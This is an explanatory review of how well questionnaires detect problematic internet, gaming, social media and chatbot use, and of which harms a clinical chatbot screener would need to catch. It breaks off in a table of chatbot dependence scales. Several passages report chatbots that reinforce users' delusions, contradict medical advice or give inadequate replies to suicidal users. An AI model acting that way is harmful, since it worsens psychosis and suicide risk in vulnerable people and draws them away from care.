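Many people score in the disputed range. In *Internet Addiction Test (IAT)*, Faraci, Craparo and colleagues (2013) gave the Italian version to 485 college students, and 36.3% scored between 40 and 69. The Tehran cutoff would classify nearly all of that 36.3% as dependent, while a cutoff of 70 would exclude them all.

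A cutoff of 70, however, misses most patients. *Usefulness of Young's Internet addiction test for clinical populations* (2013) tested 52 people at a university hospital's internet-addiction clinic, who all had internet addiction as their main complaint. Their average score was 62.8, and only 42% reached 70, the level that indicates significant problems.

A lower cutoff would have caught more of the patients. But the scores also did not distinguish mild cases from severe ones, and they were not associated with how long the problem had lasted. With a sample of only 52, the study could have missed modest differences, and it had no comparison group of people without the problem. Still, a test of severity should probably give higher scores to patients whom clinicians consider worse off.

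### A scale that psychiatrists checked

The Compulsive Internet Use Scale, which Dutch researchers published in 2009, asks how often people have 14 experiences typical of compulsive use. Scores run from 0 to 56. Researchers proposed a cutoff of 24 for the Lithuanian version after testing the scale on students, according to *Q-single* (Jakiene, Király and colleagues, 2025).

The Chen Internet Addiction Scale, from Taiwan, has better evidence for its cutoffs. In *Screening for Internet Addiction* (2005), Chih-Hung Ko's group compared 454 secondary-school pupils' answers with psychiatrists' diagnostic interviews and chose two cutoffs. The 58-point cutoff identified 85.6% of the pupils whom the psychiatrists considered addicted, which makes it suitable for screening before an interview. The 64-point cutoff had the highest overall accuracy, classifying 87.6% of pupils correctly.

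A chatbot screener needs this kind of study. But the psychiatrists had no accepted diagnosis to apply, so Ko's group also had to develop the criteria. To do so, Ko, Yen and colleagues (2005) had seven psychiatrists interview 468 adolescents and tested 13 candidate criteria. Sue-Huei Chen, who created the scale, was a co-author, so the interviews and the questionnaire were probably based on a shared idea of internet addiction, and some agreement between them is to be expected.

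The cutoffs also changed when the group studied older students. In *Proposed diagnostic criteria and the screening and diagnosing tool of Internet addiction*, Ko, Yen and colleagues (2009) studied 216 college students and set the cutoffs at 64 points for screening and 68 for diagnosis. A score of 65, which was enough to diagnose a school student, was therefore only a reason to interview a college student.

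### Gaming and social media

In 2013, DSM-5 listed nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and required five of them. Researchers turned the criteria into questions, and many used five yes answers as the cutoff. But DSM-5 also requires gaming to cause clinically significant impairment or distress, and five yes answers don't establish that. A player might reach five by thinking about a game constantly, wanting to play longer, missing it when away, playing to forget a bad day and losing interest in other hobbies, and still be doing well at work and at home.

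The Social Media Disorder Scale has nine similar yes-or-no questions about the past year. Its usual cutoffs come from latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use* explains that researchers analyzed a representative sample of Dutch adolescents and found three groups, which they named normative users (no more than one symptom), at-risk users (two to five) and problematic users (six or more). Because the method uses only the teenagers' answers, it can identify those who say yes much more often than others but can't show that they are unwell.

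Other social media scales start from a general theory of behavioural addiction with six components. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* lists them as salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts and daily life), tolerance, mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict. The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale has one question for each. Such a scale is easy to adapt to a new product. *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)* took the 18 questions from which the Bergen scale came and changed "Facebook" to "Social Networks". Some chatbot dependence scales have a similar origin.

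### PRIUSS-3, the nearest thing to a short screener

The Problematic and Risky Internet Use Screening Scale (PRIUSS) began as a long questionnaire, though its developers wanted a few questions that would fit into an ordinary appointment, as clinicians now want for chatbots. In *The Problematic and Risky Internet Use Screening Scale (PRIUSS) for Adolescents*, Jelenchick, Eickhoff and colleagues (2014) drew up questions from a literature review and from concept mapping, a structured way of collecting and sorting ideas about a problem, then gave them to 714 students aged 18 to 25 at two universities.

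The resulting scale has 18 questions about the past six months, which people answer on a scale from "never" (zero points) to "very often" (four points). Several ask about consequences, including lost sleep, neglected responsibilities and worse performance at school. The guidance sheet, *Problematic and Risky Internet Use Screening Scale (PRIUSS)*, proposes a cutoff of 25 out of 72, citing a conference abstract. A person can reach 25 by answering "sometimes" (two points) to seven questions and "rarely" (one point) to the other eleven.

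*Development and Testing of a 3-Item Screening Tool for Problematic Internet Use* (2016) introduced the short version. The researchers recruited 1,079 adolescents and young adults from schools and colleges in six states and two countries. They used separate groups of participants to build and test the screener, a precaution that Ewing and Rouse did not take with CAGE. They first picked the three candidate versions whose scores most closely followed those of the 18-question scale. After comparing the candidates on several measures, including sensitivity and specificity, they chose one and tested it in two further groups.

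The PRIUSS-3 questions concern anxiety, feelings of withdrawal when away from the internet, and loss of motivation to do other things. With a cutoff of three points out of 12, PRIUSS-3 had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 69%. The developers advise giving the full 18 questions to everyone who screens positive.

The 100% sensitivity of the three questions was measured against the long PRIUSS, which contains the same three questions, so it doesn't show that they found every young person whom the internet was harming. The Swedish comparison of the AUDIT-C with the full AUDIT had the same overlap, but researchers had at least tested the full AUDIT against other evidence of drinking problems. If the long PRIUSS wrongly classifies enthusiastic users as harmed, the short one will too.

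The cutoff is also very low. Someone who answers "rarely" to all three questions scores three and screens positive. In *The Role of Mental Well-Being and Perceived Parental Supportiveness*, a study of adolescents and their parents, the adolescents' average score was 4.72, well above the cutoff.

*Measuring Problematic Internet Use, Internet Gaming Disorder, and Social Media Addiction* (Moreno, Riddle and colleagues, 2022) reports that 53.6% of 6,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 screened positive on PRIUSS-3. It contrasts this with a rate of about 4% among college students, which it says was measured with the longer scale, but the study it cites was published in 2011, three years before that scale. The guidance sheet gives a rate of 11% for adolescents.

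Moreno and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that PRIUSS-3 trades specificity for sensitivity. That trade-off explains only part of the gap. If 4% to 11% of the young adults had scored high on the long version, about 34% to 39% would have been positive on the short one, based on the published accuracy figures. The rest may come from the sample, which the researchers recruited through an online survey panel, or from a real change over time.

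It may also come from the wording. The 2016 abstract describes the anxiety question as being about anxiety when away from the internet. *The Role of Mental Well-Being and Perceived Parental Supportiveness* and a 2026 study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use (PIU) and Fear of Missing*, instead give a question about increased social anxiety *due to* internet use. Moreno and colleagues quote a question about feeling irritated when away from the internet. These are three separate questions in the 18-question scale, and a shy teenager who finds the internet a relief might answer "often" to one and "never" to another. It is therefore hard to be sure that every study used the same screener.

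### Why the counts vary so much

The same 6,000 young adults also answered a nine-question gaming scale and a six-question social media scale. On the gaming scale, 24.3% were positive, compared with 3.4% on the social media scale, and 60% were positive on at least one of the three scales. The scales probably have different thresholds, so it would be odd to conclude that most young Americans have a technology disorder, or that gaming disorder is seven times as common as social media addiction.

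Prevalence estimates vary widely even for a single platform or country. Moreno and colleagues cite studies of Facebook addiction with rates from 1.6% to 8.6%, and two Chinese studies of social media addiction with rates of 12% and 34%. Young's manual gives rates of 6% for internet users in general and 14% for college students in the 1990s. Some of this variation must be real, since students and the general public use the internet differently, but nobody can say how much without an accepted way to identify a true case.

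Researchers also disagree about how many things the scales measure. They usually investigate this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the 20 questions in the Internet Addiction Test measured one condition, they should form one group, or at least the same few groups each time.

Studies disagree about how many groups, or factors, the 20 questions in the Internet Addiction Test form. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the Arabic Social Media Addiction Scale* describes one analysis that found six factors and another that found three after dropping three questions. The first had only 86 participants, too few for a stable result with 20 questions, but larger samples haven't settled the matter. *The Six-Item Version of the Internet Addiction Test* reports that researchers have validated the test in more than 20 languages besides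 English, with some studies supporting a single factor and others finding that two fit better.

A total score adds all the answers together. One patient may get 50 points mostly from thinking about the internet and looking forward to being online, and another mostly from neglected work and arguments at home. If preoccupation and harm are separate things, a clinician would need to respond very differently to these two patients, even though their scores are the same.

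High scores also often go with depression and anxiety. In Moreno and colleagues' survey, scores on PRIUSS-3 and the social media scale correlated at around 0.4 with symptoms of both, and gaming scores at between 0.27 and 0.34. These correlations are moderate, so the scales don't simply measure depression. But some of the questions overlap. One PRIUSS-3 question is about losing motivation to do other things, and one on the survey's depression questionnaire is about having little interest in doing things. A depressed student could easily say yes to both, and might blame the internet because of how the PRIUSS-3 question is worded.

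Moreno and colleagues see a practical use for the overlap, since a positive result could prompt a clinic to check for depression. That is reasonable, although a clinic can also ask about depression directly. Young's manual advises caution in using the Internet Addiction Test with patients who have other psychiatric conditions, because those conditions may better explain their answers. Many of the patients a psychiatrist would want to screen about chatbots have such conditions.

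### Enthusiasm and addiction

Preoccupation is a worrying symptom in a gambler, but a good sign in someone who has just started learning the cello. In 2007 the psychologists John Charlton and Ian Danforth studied players of an online game and argued that some supposed signs of addiction are signs of high engagement, meaning strong but healthy involvement. These peripheral criteria included thinking about the game a lot and wanting to play more. The core criteria for addiction included conflict with other people or duties, withdrawal symptoms, and relapse after trying to stop.

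*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) found a similar division in a much larger sample. It analysed answers to the Social Media Disorder Scale from 190,335 pupils in 40 countries, with an average age of 13.6, who took part in the 2017 Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study. In most regions, a model that separated preoccupation and tolerance from the other seven questions fitted the answers better than a single-factor model.

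The two-factor model fit only slightly better than the single-factor model, scoring 0.981 against 0.978 on a common index where one is a perfect fit. That difference alone would hardly justify rewriting the scale. The comparison with the pupils' wellbeing matters more, because preoccupation and tolerance had almost no association with psychological symptoms, sleep problems or life satisfaction. Saying yes to both put a pupil two symptoms closer to the "problematic" category, even though that pupil was hardly more likely to be doing badly.

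The other seven questions did only somewhat better, with weak associations, so dropping the two questions about engagement would remove some false alarms but would not make the scale a good measure of harm. In the analysis, only 23% of the model's parameters were the same across regions, so a yes may not mean quite the same thing in different countries.

The question about escape may cause a similar problem. *Problematic social media use, mental health, and substance use in Czech adolescents* reports answers from more than 14,000 pupils in the 2022 round of the survey. Among girls, 48.7% said yes to the eighth question, which in the usual order of the scale asks about using social media to escape negative feelings. Only 15.5% said yes to the ninth, about serious conflict with family. Going online to feel better is evidently common and may be a sensible way to get through a bad evening. A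 chatbot scale with this question would count everyone who uses a chatbot for comfort as having a symptom.

It is also unclear what a high total means for an individual pupil. *Problematic social media use and psychosocial conditions* points out that high scorers as a group have more trouble with sleep, bullying, family support and much else. A small number of pupils might have all these difficulties at once, or different pupils might have different ones, and group averages can't show which is the case.

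### Are most people addicted to their friends?

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested this way of building scales by applying it to spending time with friends, which is not considered a disorder. In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, they took questions from four published social media scales and replaced mentions of Facebook or social media with spending time with friends. This gave them 37 statements, such as "I often think about the times I've spent with friends", and 807 people, recruited mainly through British universities, said how far they agreed with each.

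The questionnaire passed most of the tests researchers normally apply to such scales. Respondents gave similar answers four weeks later. People with higher scores spent more time with friends and were more inclined to take certain kinds of risk. The statements fell into three groups, covering thoughts about friends, disruption to the rest of life, and emotional reactions.

Satchell and colleagues counted participants as addicted to their friends if they scored at least three out of five on most of the questions, a cutoff that the developers of the Bergen Facebook scale had suggested. By this rule, 69% of the participants were addicted. The developers had also suggested a stricter rule, which requires at least three on every question. Applied to the same answers, that rule classified only five people (0.6%) as addicted.

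The friends questionnaire is a little unfair to the Bergen scale it parodies. The Bergen rule requires qualifying answers to four of six questions, or two-thirds, while Satchell and colleagues required only 19 of 37, just over half. Requiring two-thirds would have lowered the share classified as addicted to roughly a third of participants, judging by the average and spread of the answers. A three on the Bergen scale also means that something happens sometimes, while on the friends questionnaire it means "neither agree nor disagree". People could therefore be classified as addicted to their friends by giving neutral answers.

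Even if only a third of participants qualified, the result would be absurd. The questionnaire's content helps explain it. Twenty of the 37 statements are about thinking of friends and wanting to be with them, and the average answer to these was above the midpoint. Another 11 are about disruption, such as neglecting work or sleep, and their average was well below it. Since the cutoff was 19 statements, a person could qualify on the first group alone, without reporting any harm.

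Satchell and colleagues intended the questionnaire as satire. It shows that steady answers and plausible correlations are not enough to establish that a disorder exists, because a scale for a made-up disorder can have both. It doesn't show that social media is harmless. The method also doesn't always classify large numbers of people as addicted. Satchell and colleagues describe an earlier satirical study by Calvo and colleagues, which found that regular players of Star Wars card games did not qualify as pathologically addicted.

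### Gaming disorder and the patients who want help

The World Health Organization defined gaming disorder more narrowly in ICD-11, which its member states adopted in 2019. A patient must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and keep gaming, or game more, despite negative consequences. The gaming must also cause significant impairment in family life, friendships, study, work or another important part of life, normally over at least a year. The definition does not include preoccupation and tolerance, which caused major problems in the scales, as separate criteria.

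The decision was controversial. In 2017, researchers led by Espen Aarseth argued that the evidence was poor, that the proposal relied too much on ideas from gambling and drug addiction, and that a formal diagnosis would lead people to treat healthy players as ill. Supporters, including John Saunders, who had led the main test of AUDIT, replied that clinics were already seeing patients with serious gaming problems and that a clear definition would help to treat and study them.

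Both sides have a point, and requiring impairment answers part of the objection. A teenager who plays for five hours a day but sleeps, passes exams and sees friends doesn't meet the ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder. But that diagnosis covers only gaming. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* notes that neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 contains a diagnosis of internet addiction or social media addiction. A clinician could use ICD-11's residual category for other addictive behaviours, which Jakiene and colleagues suggest may fit some problems with social media, shopping or pornography.

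Other people seek treatment for their internet use, such as the 52 patients at the hospital clinic. *Treatment outcomes using CBT-IA with Internet-addicted patients* describes 128 clients at Young's own treatment centre, of whom 116 met her cutoff of at least five criteria. A clinician who relied on that cutoff would have turned away the other 12, who met only four criteria but had serious problems because of their internet use. The centre included them in the study.

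These patients are good evidence that some people suffer, or at least believe they suffer, because of how they use the internet, but weaker evidence for a separate disorder. Young notes that patients often arrive with signs of depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and that the internet problem emerges only later. A clinician then has to work out which came first, and can't tell from any of the questionnaires in this section.

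Jakiene and colleagues tried to screen for impairment alone by asking Lithuanian students one yes-or-no question, whether internet use had significantly impaired their daily activities or relationships. In the larger of two surveys, 96 of 524 students (18.3%) said yes. The average score on the Compulsive Internet Use Scale in the same survey was 22.1, just below the cutoff of 24, so probably more than two in five students scored in the problematic range. Many of them evidently did not think internet use had significantly impaired their lives.

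They may have been right, or they may not have noticed the damage. The survey ran between December 2020 and February 2021, during the pandemic, when students had to do much of their work and socializing online. The researchers compared the single question only with other questionnaires, and no clinician interviewed the students, so we don't know how many of the 96, or of the 428 who said no, had a problem that a professional would have recognized.

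## Which harms would the question have to detect?

The Lithuanian students who answered one question about impairment had to decide for themselves what counted as damage. Patients answering a chatbot screener could make that decision too. But one question may not detect both the problem of a man who stays up until four in the morning because he can't stop chatting and that of a woman who has come to believe the chatbot reads her mind.

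Researchers and clinicians have described at least seven kinds of harm that a screener might look for. The evidence is very uneven. There is a randomized trial on emotional reliance, for example, but little more than an anecdote on reassurance seeking.

### Compulsive use

Some people repeatedly try and fail to control their chatbot use. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes one user who wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

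The comment comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 794 posts and comments on the discussion site Reddit and found 334 in which people described their own addictive use. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. Preoccupation with the chatbot was the most common, appearing in 55% of the 197, while 32% described conflict with other activities and 23% described failing to cut down. The real share with conflicts may be higher, because nobody asked about conflicts and some people may not have mentioned them.

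These accounts are good evidence that compulsive use exists, but they don't show how common it is. They also come from people who had already noticed a problem, and a screener would find those people most easily.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 American adults for a year. In August 2024, at the end of a five-week experiment, participants said why they used AI: to find information or learn, for entertainment, for company, or to escape from problems. A year later they reported how often they used AI and what for, and rated ten statements about problematic use, which the researchers define as use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. Stronger motivation of any kind in 2024 was associated with more problematic use in 2025.

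The researchers estimated that using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, accounted for about 60% of this link, and frequency of use for 18%. They warn that these percentages are unstable in such a small sample. Participants also reported their purposes and their problems in the same 2025 survey, so the study can't show that emotional use came before the problems.

Part of the association may come from overlap between the questions. The researchers took most of their statements from a scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using AI "to manage my feelings". They also left out the scale's question about failed attempts to cut down, the most direct sign of compulsive use, because another part of the survey covered it. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint, so the results mostly describe differences among people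 without a serious problem.

Even so, the study suggests that a clinician learns more from asking what a patient uses a chatbot for than from asking how often they use it. But using one for emotional purposes is at most a warning sign. On five-point scales, participants averaged 2.7 for emotional purposes and only 1.6 for problematic use, so a question about emotional purposes would flag many people who have no problem.

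### Emotional reliance that displaces people

Depending on a chatbot for comfort becomes harmful when the chatbot replaces people the patient needs. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study logged in every day, talked to the bot as if they were in a relationship and neglected more important things.

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that replacing human relationships with a chatbot might matter even if the chatbot is kind and attentive. A chatbot has no real needs, so its user gets no practice in negotiating with a partner or making sacrifices for one. Their argument is based on research on human relationships and doesn't show that many chatbot users lose those skills.

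The best experiment so far is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

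On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes. If chatbot use caused them, they show one way a patient could be content with a chatbot but worse off for using it.

Personal conversations left people very slightly lonelier than conversations on topics of their choice (regression coefficient of 0.03), but also very slightly less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). A single score that added loneliness and dependence together would have partly cancelled out these differences.

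In the trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

### Delusions and mania

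*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began discussing her marriage with a chatbot. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked to her husband less. The replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she concluded he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

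She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use. She had also been preparing to return to a demanding job and caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, so it is impossible to say how much the chatbot contributed.

A manic episode can develop much faster. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. His behaviour had been escalating for only a week when he came to the emergency department. A yearly questionnaire would have had little chance of detecting the episode.

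AI psychosis seems to be rare in patient records. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the relevant notes. They classified 28 of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and rarely seemed to have triggered symptoms. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis.

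An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also reported 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI were neutral. Chatbots evidently don't harm every patient with psychosis, and the real share of neutral cases is probably larger, since staff have less reason to record them.

A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. The most common harms were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks there are many more cases. He may well be right, because the search could find only what staff had recorded. But staff can also blame a chatbot for an episode that would have happened anyway.

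Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it, and long nights with a chatbot might be similar. If so, a question about sudden heavy use could still help a clinician, although taking away the chatbot might not help the patient.

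Chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, so some harm is plausible. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs. Another team gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT, and each version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies (*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, Psychiatric News). But a study of replies can't show how users would have fared without a chatbot.

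### Conversations during a suicidal crisis

A person in despair may tell only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. Whether this is harmful depends on how the chatbot replies and whether the person then gets help. In the Danish records, chatbot use seemed to make some patients' suicidal thoughts worse, but Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help to prevent suicide.

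The replies also change with each new model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. In OpenAI's own automated scoring, 91% of the newer version's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% of the older version's. The risk in telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may therefore be different next year, even if patients behave the same way.

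If a patient has discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, those thoughts are urgent for a clinician whatever the chatbot said. A screener that counted such a conversation as one point towards a total would be dangerous, because a patient could report it and still score below the cutoff.

### What OpenAI's estimates count

In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German psychotherapy clinic, cites OpenAI data showing that more than a million users show signs of severe distress.

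OpenAI counted people whose conversations contained certain signs, so these figures do not measure the prevalence of any condition. The count would miss a user with delusions who asks only for recipes, and it might include a novelist working on a suicidal character.

False alarms could also inflate the count. A system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would report a rate of 0.1% even if nobody had psychosis or mania, which is higher than OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It also notes that some users appear in more than one category, so adding the three rates would count them more than once.

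The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people who mentioned suicide would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have felt better after the conversation. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and it does not seem to have published newer estimates.

### Reassurance seeking

People with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often ask for reassurance repeatedly, because each answer relieves the worry only briefly. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who gives ChatGPT the same prompt about an ache or pain 20 times a day. ChatGPT tells her that it sounds normal and lists the symptoms that would be a reason to call a doctor. Each reply is reasonable, but the chatbot keeps answering where a husband or a nurse would notice the repetition, and Sarma thinks this could make her anxiety worse.

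This is a second-hand account of one patient, so it is weak evidence that chatbots worsen anxiety. She might otherwise have asked a search engine or her family the same question. But a screening question about hours of use would miss her, since asking 20 times might take only 15 minutes a day. Unlike most of these harms, reassurance seeking involves an event that patients can count.

### Substitution for needed care

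A patient might cancel an appointment because a chatbot seems to be enough, or stop taking medication because the chatbot agreed it was unnecessary. The chatbot used by the man in Shah and Morrin's report contradicted medical advice, but there is very little evidence on how often patients go without care as a result.

High rates of chatbot use don't show that people are using chatbots instead of therapists. The German study cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people in various samples use chatbots for mental health, and reports that hardly any estimates exist for patients in clinics. Many of the people who use chatbots this way may already be in treatment, may not need it or may be unable to get it. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot during a six-month wait for therapy isn't using it instead of a therapist.

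A chatbot can also lead people to seek care. One Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study relied heavily on a "comfort bot" and said it had helped them get medical help. A question about using a chatbot "like a therapist" would also count this person, so a screener would have to ask about care that the patient avoided or gave up.

### Cognitive over-reliance

Some people hand so much of their thinking to a chatbot that their own skill or judgment suffers. A student might get good marks all year for essays written with a chatbot and then be unable to write one in an exam. Shen and colleagues found reports of changes in mental abilities, including a decline in writing ability, in 24 of the 197 Reddit entries that described symptoms.

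The most relevant longitudinal evidence, cited by Suh and colleagues, is a year-long study of cancer specialists by Upol Ehsan's group. It found that immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. The specialists were not patients with a mental health problem, and it isn't clear what a psychiatrist should do about such a loss. Schools and employers can detect this loss more easily because they can test people without AI tools.

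### What can patients notice?

For most of these harms, patients could probably report some of the facts but might not recognize them as harm or connect them with the chatbot.

| Harm | What a patient could probably report | What a patient might miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsive use** | Failed attempts to stop or cut down | Loss of control, if they have never tried to stop |
| **Displacement of people** | Seeing friends less often | That the chatbot is part of the reason |
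| **Delusions or mania** | Less sleep, more hours with the chatbot | That the belief is false or the mood abnormal |
| **Suicidal crisis** | Having told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Whether its replies made things worse |
| **Reassurance seeking** | Asking the same thing many times a day | That the answers keep the worry going |
| **Substitution for care** | Cancelled appointments, stopped medication | That they needed the care |
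| **Cognitive over-reliance** | Difficulty working without the chatbot | A slow loss of skill or judgment |

Delusions are the hardest harm to detect. A woman who believes that her husband is sending her messages through a chatbot will not call her chatbot use a problem, because she thinks the problem is her husband. Treuer and Incze's patient also saw no problem with her use in the early months, when she felt understood and her mood improved. If a clinician had asked her then whether the chatbot was causing her any difficulties, she would probably have said no. She might have given more useful answers about how late she stayed up and how often she talked to her husband.

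Relatives sometimes notice what a patient doesn't mention. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of treatment. His parents reported that he had become more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Asking relatives could help in such cases, but it takes longer than a screener should and requires relatives who live with the patient or see them often.

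Patients may also be open about using a chatbot but not about what they tell it. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that this has happened in some reported cases of psychosis. A clinician who hears "yes, I use ChatGPT in the evenings" might reasonably move on without learning that the patient is discussing a secret mission with it.

### Do the harms rise and fall together?

A total score would be useful only if these harms tended to occur together, as fever, a cough and aching muscles do in flu. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 study of users of the role-play app Character.AI, provides some evidence for a single score of how intensely people use chatbots. The researchers tested whether the study's seven-question scale should give one score or separate scores for how much people used chatbots and how attached they felt. The two-factor model fitted slightly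 better, but the factors correlated at 0.88, so the researchers kept one score. That is sensible for measuring intensity, but it doesn't show that people who are attached to a chatbot also stop seeing their doctor or lose the ability to write.

One harm can also lead to another. Treuer and Incze's patient relied on the chatbot for comfort, then slept less and withdrew from people, and finally became delusional. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk develops over days or weeks, and that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal may come before a crisis. If so, screening for these early signs might catch several harms before they become severe. But nobody knows what share of people with these signs go on to have a crisis, and it is probably small.

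On balance, the evidence favours keeping the harms separate. Loneliness and dependence moved in opposite directions when Fang and colleagues changed the topic of conversation. Suh and colleagues found no association between problematic use and reporting a mental health condition at follow-up, although a single yes-or-no item is a crude measure of mental health.

Shen and colleagues also found large differences among people who called themselves addicted, identifying 125 cases of immersion in role-play, 86 of attachment to a chatbot as a companion, and 13 of endless information seeking. Among the entries that mentioned symptoms, 36% of those about companions described difficulty managing emotions, compared with 17% of those about role-play. Some users said hobbies such as writing or gaming helped, while those attached to a companion reported benefiting most from building relationships with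 people. As with the internet scales, a total score would hide these differences.

Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that asks separately about dependence on chatbots for tasks, dependence on them for relationships, and beliefs about AI, such as whether a chatbot has feelings. Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but that the combination may be concerning. Requiring a combination for a positive result would help avoid flagging people who simply like their chatbot, but it could miss a patient with one severe problem. The woman who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day, for example, may have friends, do her job without its help and know that it is a machine.

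If a screener had one yes-or-no question for each of the seven harms and a cutoff of two, a man who had stopped taking his medication because of a chatbot, but had no other problem with it, would score one and screen negative. A student who saw her friends a little less and found essays hard to write without ChatGPT would score two and be referred for assessment, though the man is the one who needs it.

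### One broad question, several questions or one harm

A broad question would ask whether chatbot use has caused problems in any part of the patient's life. It is short, and it can pick up harms that a list might leave out, such as the eating disorders in the Danish records. But it relies on the patient's insight, so it would work worst for delusions.

A question that asked whether "AI" was causing problems would also produce some false alarms. In the Vanderbilt records, 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. These patients might well say yes, and they would need care, but not for chatbot use.

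Clinicians could ask several questions, each about facts that patients can report, and would know from a yes what to follow up. But each added question would increase the share of people wrongly flagged. If four questions each had a specificity of 95% and their errors were unrelated, about 19% of people with none of the harms would say yes to at least one. With seven questions, about 30% would. In practice, these shares would be somewhat lower because the same people would often give several of the wrong answers.

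Developers could also choose one harm and try to detect it well. Compulsive use, whether or not it counts as an addiction, is the obvious candidate for a general clinic because patients can say whether they have tried and failed to cut down. But a screener for compulsive use alone would miss the woman with the delusion about her husband if she had never tried to stop.

Psychosis linked to chatbots would be a poor target in a general clinic because it is rare. Among the 215,712 Vanderbilt patients, a question with 99% specificity would have produced more than 2,100 false alarms and found at most 28 recorded cases. Even if the true number of cases were ten times as high, there would be nearly eight false alarms for every real case. The question makes more sense in a first-episode psychosis service, where such cases are more common and staff have time to ask what the conversations were about.

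The best choice for a general clinic is probably two or three separate questions with no total score. They could cover failed attempts to cut down, neglect of people or duties, and perhaps avoidance of professional care. Clinicians would look for delusions and suicidal thoughts as they already do, and ask about chatbot use when they find either. This approach would miss cognitive over-reliance and much reassurance seeking, so calling it a screener for all harmful chatbot use would be misleading.

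## What do the existing chatbot dependence scales measure?

A clinic wouldn't need new questions if an existing scale already identified the patients whom a chatbot is harming. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) counts at least seven scales, and *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several more. The scales' developers took many of the questions from older questionnaires about gaming, smartphones and social media.

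| Scale | Questions | Where the questions came from | Tested on | Factors or scores | Retest data | Cutoff | Check against a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale** | 11 | DSM-5 gaming criteria | 1,040 Taiwanese adults | One total score | Good | None described | None described |
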